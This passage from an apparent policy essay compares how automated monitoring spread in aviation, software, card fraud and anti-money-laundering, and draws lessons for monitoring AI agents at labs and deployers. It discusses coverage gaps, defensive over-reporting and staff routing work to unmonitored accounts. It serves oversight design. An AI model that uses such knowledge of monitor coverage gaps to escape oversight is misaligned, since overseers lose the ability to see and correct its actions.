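Banks look for signs of money laundering, such as many cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Software flags the pattern, an analyst investigates, and the bank reports suspicious cases to the authorities. Most of the harm falls on the victims of the crimes that produced the money, while the bank may earn fees from the criminal's account.

Banks monitor payments mainly because the law requires them to find and report suspicious activity. Companies could meet SOX 404 by testing samples by hand, but a large bank has too many payments to monitor by hand, so in practice it needs software. Automated monitoring became nearly universal among large banks as governments tightened the rules and fined banks that fell short, especially after the September 2001 attacks.

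The false-alarm rate is high. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. Both figures make the system look somewhat worse than it is, because several alerts can lead to one report and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. Even so, most of the analysts' work produces nothing that anyone visibly uses.

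US law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports, but a bank that fails to report can face a large fine. Suppose a report costs $200 to prepare and a missed case leads to a $10 million fine. The bank then saves money by reporting any customer with more than a one-in-50,000 chance of being such a case, and nearly all its reports would be about innocent people. Economists call this defensive reporting. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts shows formally that high fines for missed cases can lead banks to file so many reports that the authorities learn less from them.

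Filing figures are consistent with this theory but don't prove it. Congress's auditors found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009) that US banks and similar institutions filed about 163,000 reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. Officials and bankers attributed the rise mainly to automated monitoring, which flagged more activity, and to well-publicised penalties against a few institutions, which led others to look harder. Probably some of the extra reports were defensive and others concerned real crimes that banks had previously missed.

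A legal duty to monitor does not guarantee coverage either. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the US in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had monitoring software throughout that period but excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers of one common type.

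### Comparing the four cases

| Condition | Flight data | Static analysis | Card fraud | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own loss from a missed problem | Very high but rare | Moderate and frequent | High and frequent, shared with merchants | Low, apart from fines |
| Mandate | None in the US; required for larger aeroplanes in the UK | None | Not the main reason | Yes |
| Legal protection | Yes, from FAA enforcement | Little need for it | Little need for it | For reporting, but not for failing to report |
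| Fit with daily work | Moderate; a separate team reviews flights | Strong in code review, weak in a separate list | Strong; part of approving a payment | Weak; a separate queue of alerts |
| Measurable benefit | Fuel and engine savings soon, safety slowly | Bugs fixed, within days | Money saved, within weeks | Hard to measure |

Monitoring spread without a general mandate where the organisation itself gained from it. Nearly every large bank bought monitoring software mainly because of a mandate, but the benefit there is the hardest to demonstrate. An organisation has a reason to improve a bad monitor if it is losing its own money, but if it mainly fears a fine, it has a reason to keep whatever monitor its regulator accepts.

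Legal protection mattered most to airlines because their monitoring recorded the mistakes of pilots, whose cooperation they needed. Card issuers did not have this problem because they were trying to catch outsiders. Fitting the tool into daily work mattered most in static analysis because thousands of developers had to act on the warnings, whereas an airline needs only a small team to read its alerts.

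Automated monitoring spread in all four cases, which limits what they can prove, because other fields may have had the same conditions and still failed to adopt it. Auditing is partly such a field. A company bears the loss from a duplicate payment and can measure what it recovers, yet automated checks spread slowly there, so bearing the loss is not enough. The conditions also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Card issuers, for example, had a loss of their own, good data and a natural point at which to act. A stronger test would cover many fields, including failures, and rate the conditions in each before looking at how far monitoring had spread.

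Comparisons within one field are more convincing. Facebook's result shows that where a warning appears can matter a great deal, even when the software stays the same. The airline figures show that large US fleets joined once pilots had some protection, though the voluntary agreements may have contributed as much as the 2001 rule.

### Which conditions labs meet

Labs resemble software companies when it comes to everyday faults in their agents, because those faults waste their own engineers' time. The monitor can also act while the agent is working, so nobody has to review a separate list of faults the next morning.

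For findings that could embarrass or incriminate them, labs are closer to US airlines before 2001. They have no equivalent of the FAA's promise, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits show how a plaintiff can use an old alert against a lab. A regulator could offer similar terms by agreeing not to penalise labs based on data from an approved monitoring programme, provided that they share summary results and fix the problems they find. The protection would not cover deliberate wrongdoing.

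The FAA's rule covers only the agency's own enforcement, so it doesn't stop a crash victim from suing. GAO describes two cases from the 1990s in which US courts rejected the airlines' broad claim that their voluntary safety records were privileged. One court restricted how the parties could use the records, and the other created a narrower privilege that a plaintiff could still overcome. A similar rule for AI would therefore not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Extending it to protect labs from victims' claims would remove one of the labs' main reasons to act on an alert.

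Monitoring an AI agent can affect the careers of the people who work with it, because a session log records what an engineer asked for as well as what the agent did. If managers use those logs to judge performance, engineers may move awkward work to a private account that isn't monitored. A lab could copy the airlines' agreements by promising not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake found through monitoring and by removing names once a case is closed.

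### Which conditions deployers meet

Deployers meet fewer of the conditions, and which ones they meet depends on what the agent does. A company whose purchasing agent can overspend is in much the same position as a card issuer. It loses its own money, the payment system can already hold an order, and the employee who requested the goods can say whether the order is right. Monitoring should spread fairly quickly for agents like this. It will spread more slowly for an agent that gives customers bad advice, because the customer bears most of the loss and may never trace it to the agent.

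Fit with daily work is the condition that deployers can change most easily. If a coding agent's warnings go to a security dashboard, developers will probably give them little attention, as Google's developers did with the FindBugs page. They would get more attention if they appeared next to the agent's proposed change while the developer was deciding whether to accept it. Companies could also switch off any check that users mostly reject, as Google does, as long as someone outside the team reviews checks for rare, severe problems. Otherwise a team could get a check switched off by rejecting warnings that are correct but inconvenient.

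A monitor needs roughly the same set-up whether it covers five agents or 500, so small deployers face the same problem as small airlines. A monitor that comes with the agent will help companies that can't afford this set-up, while protection from punishment won't.

Deployers would adopt monitoring faster under a legal duty than through any of these measures. If the law punished only missed incidents, though, companies would have the same reason as banks to report almost everything. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing examples of incidents it doesn't want reported, telling companies which reports it used, and penalising a poor monitoring process instead of each missed case. It would also need to check which agents the monitor covers, because TD Bank had monitoring software throughout the period when most of its transactions went unchecked.
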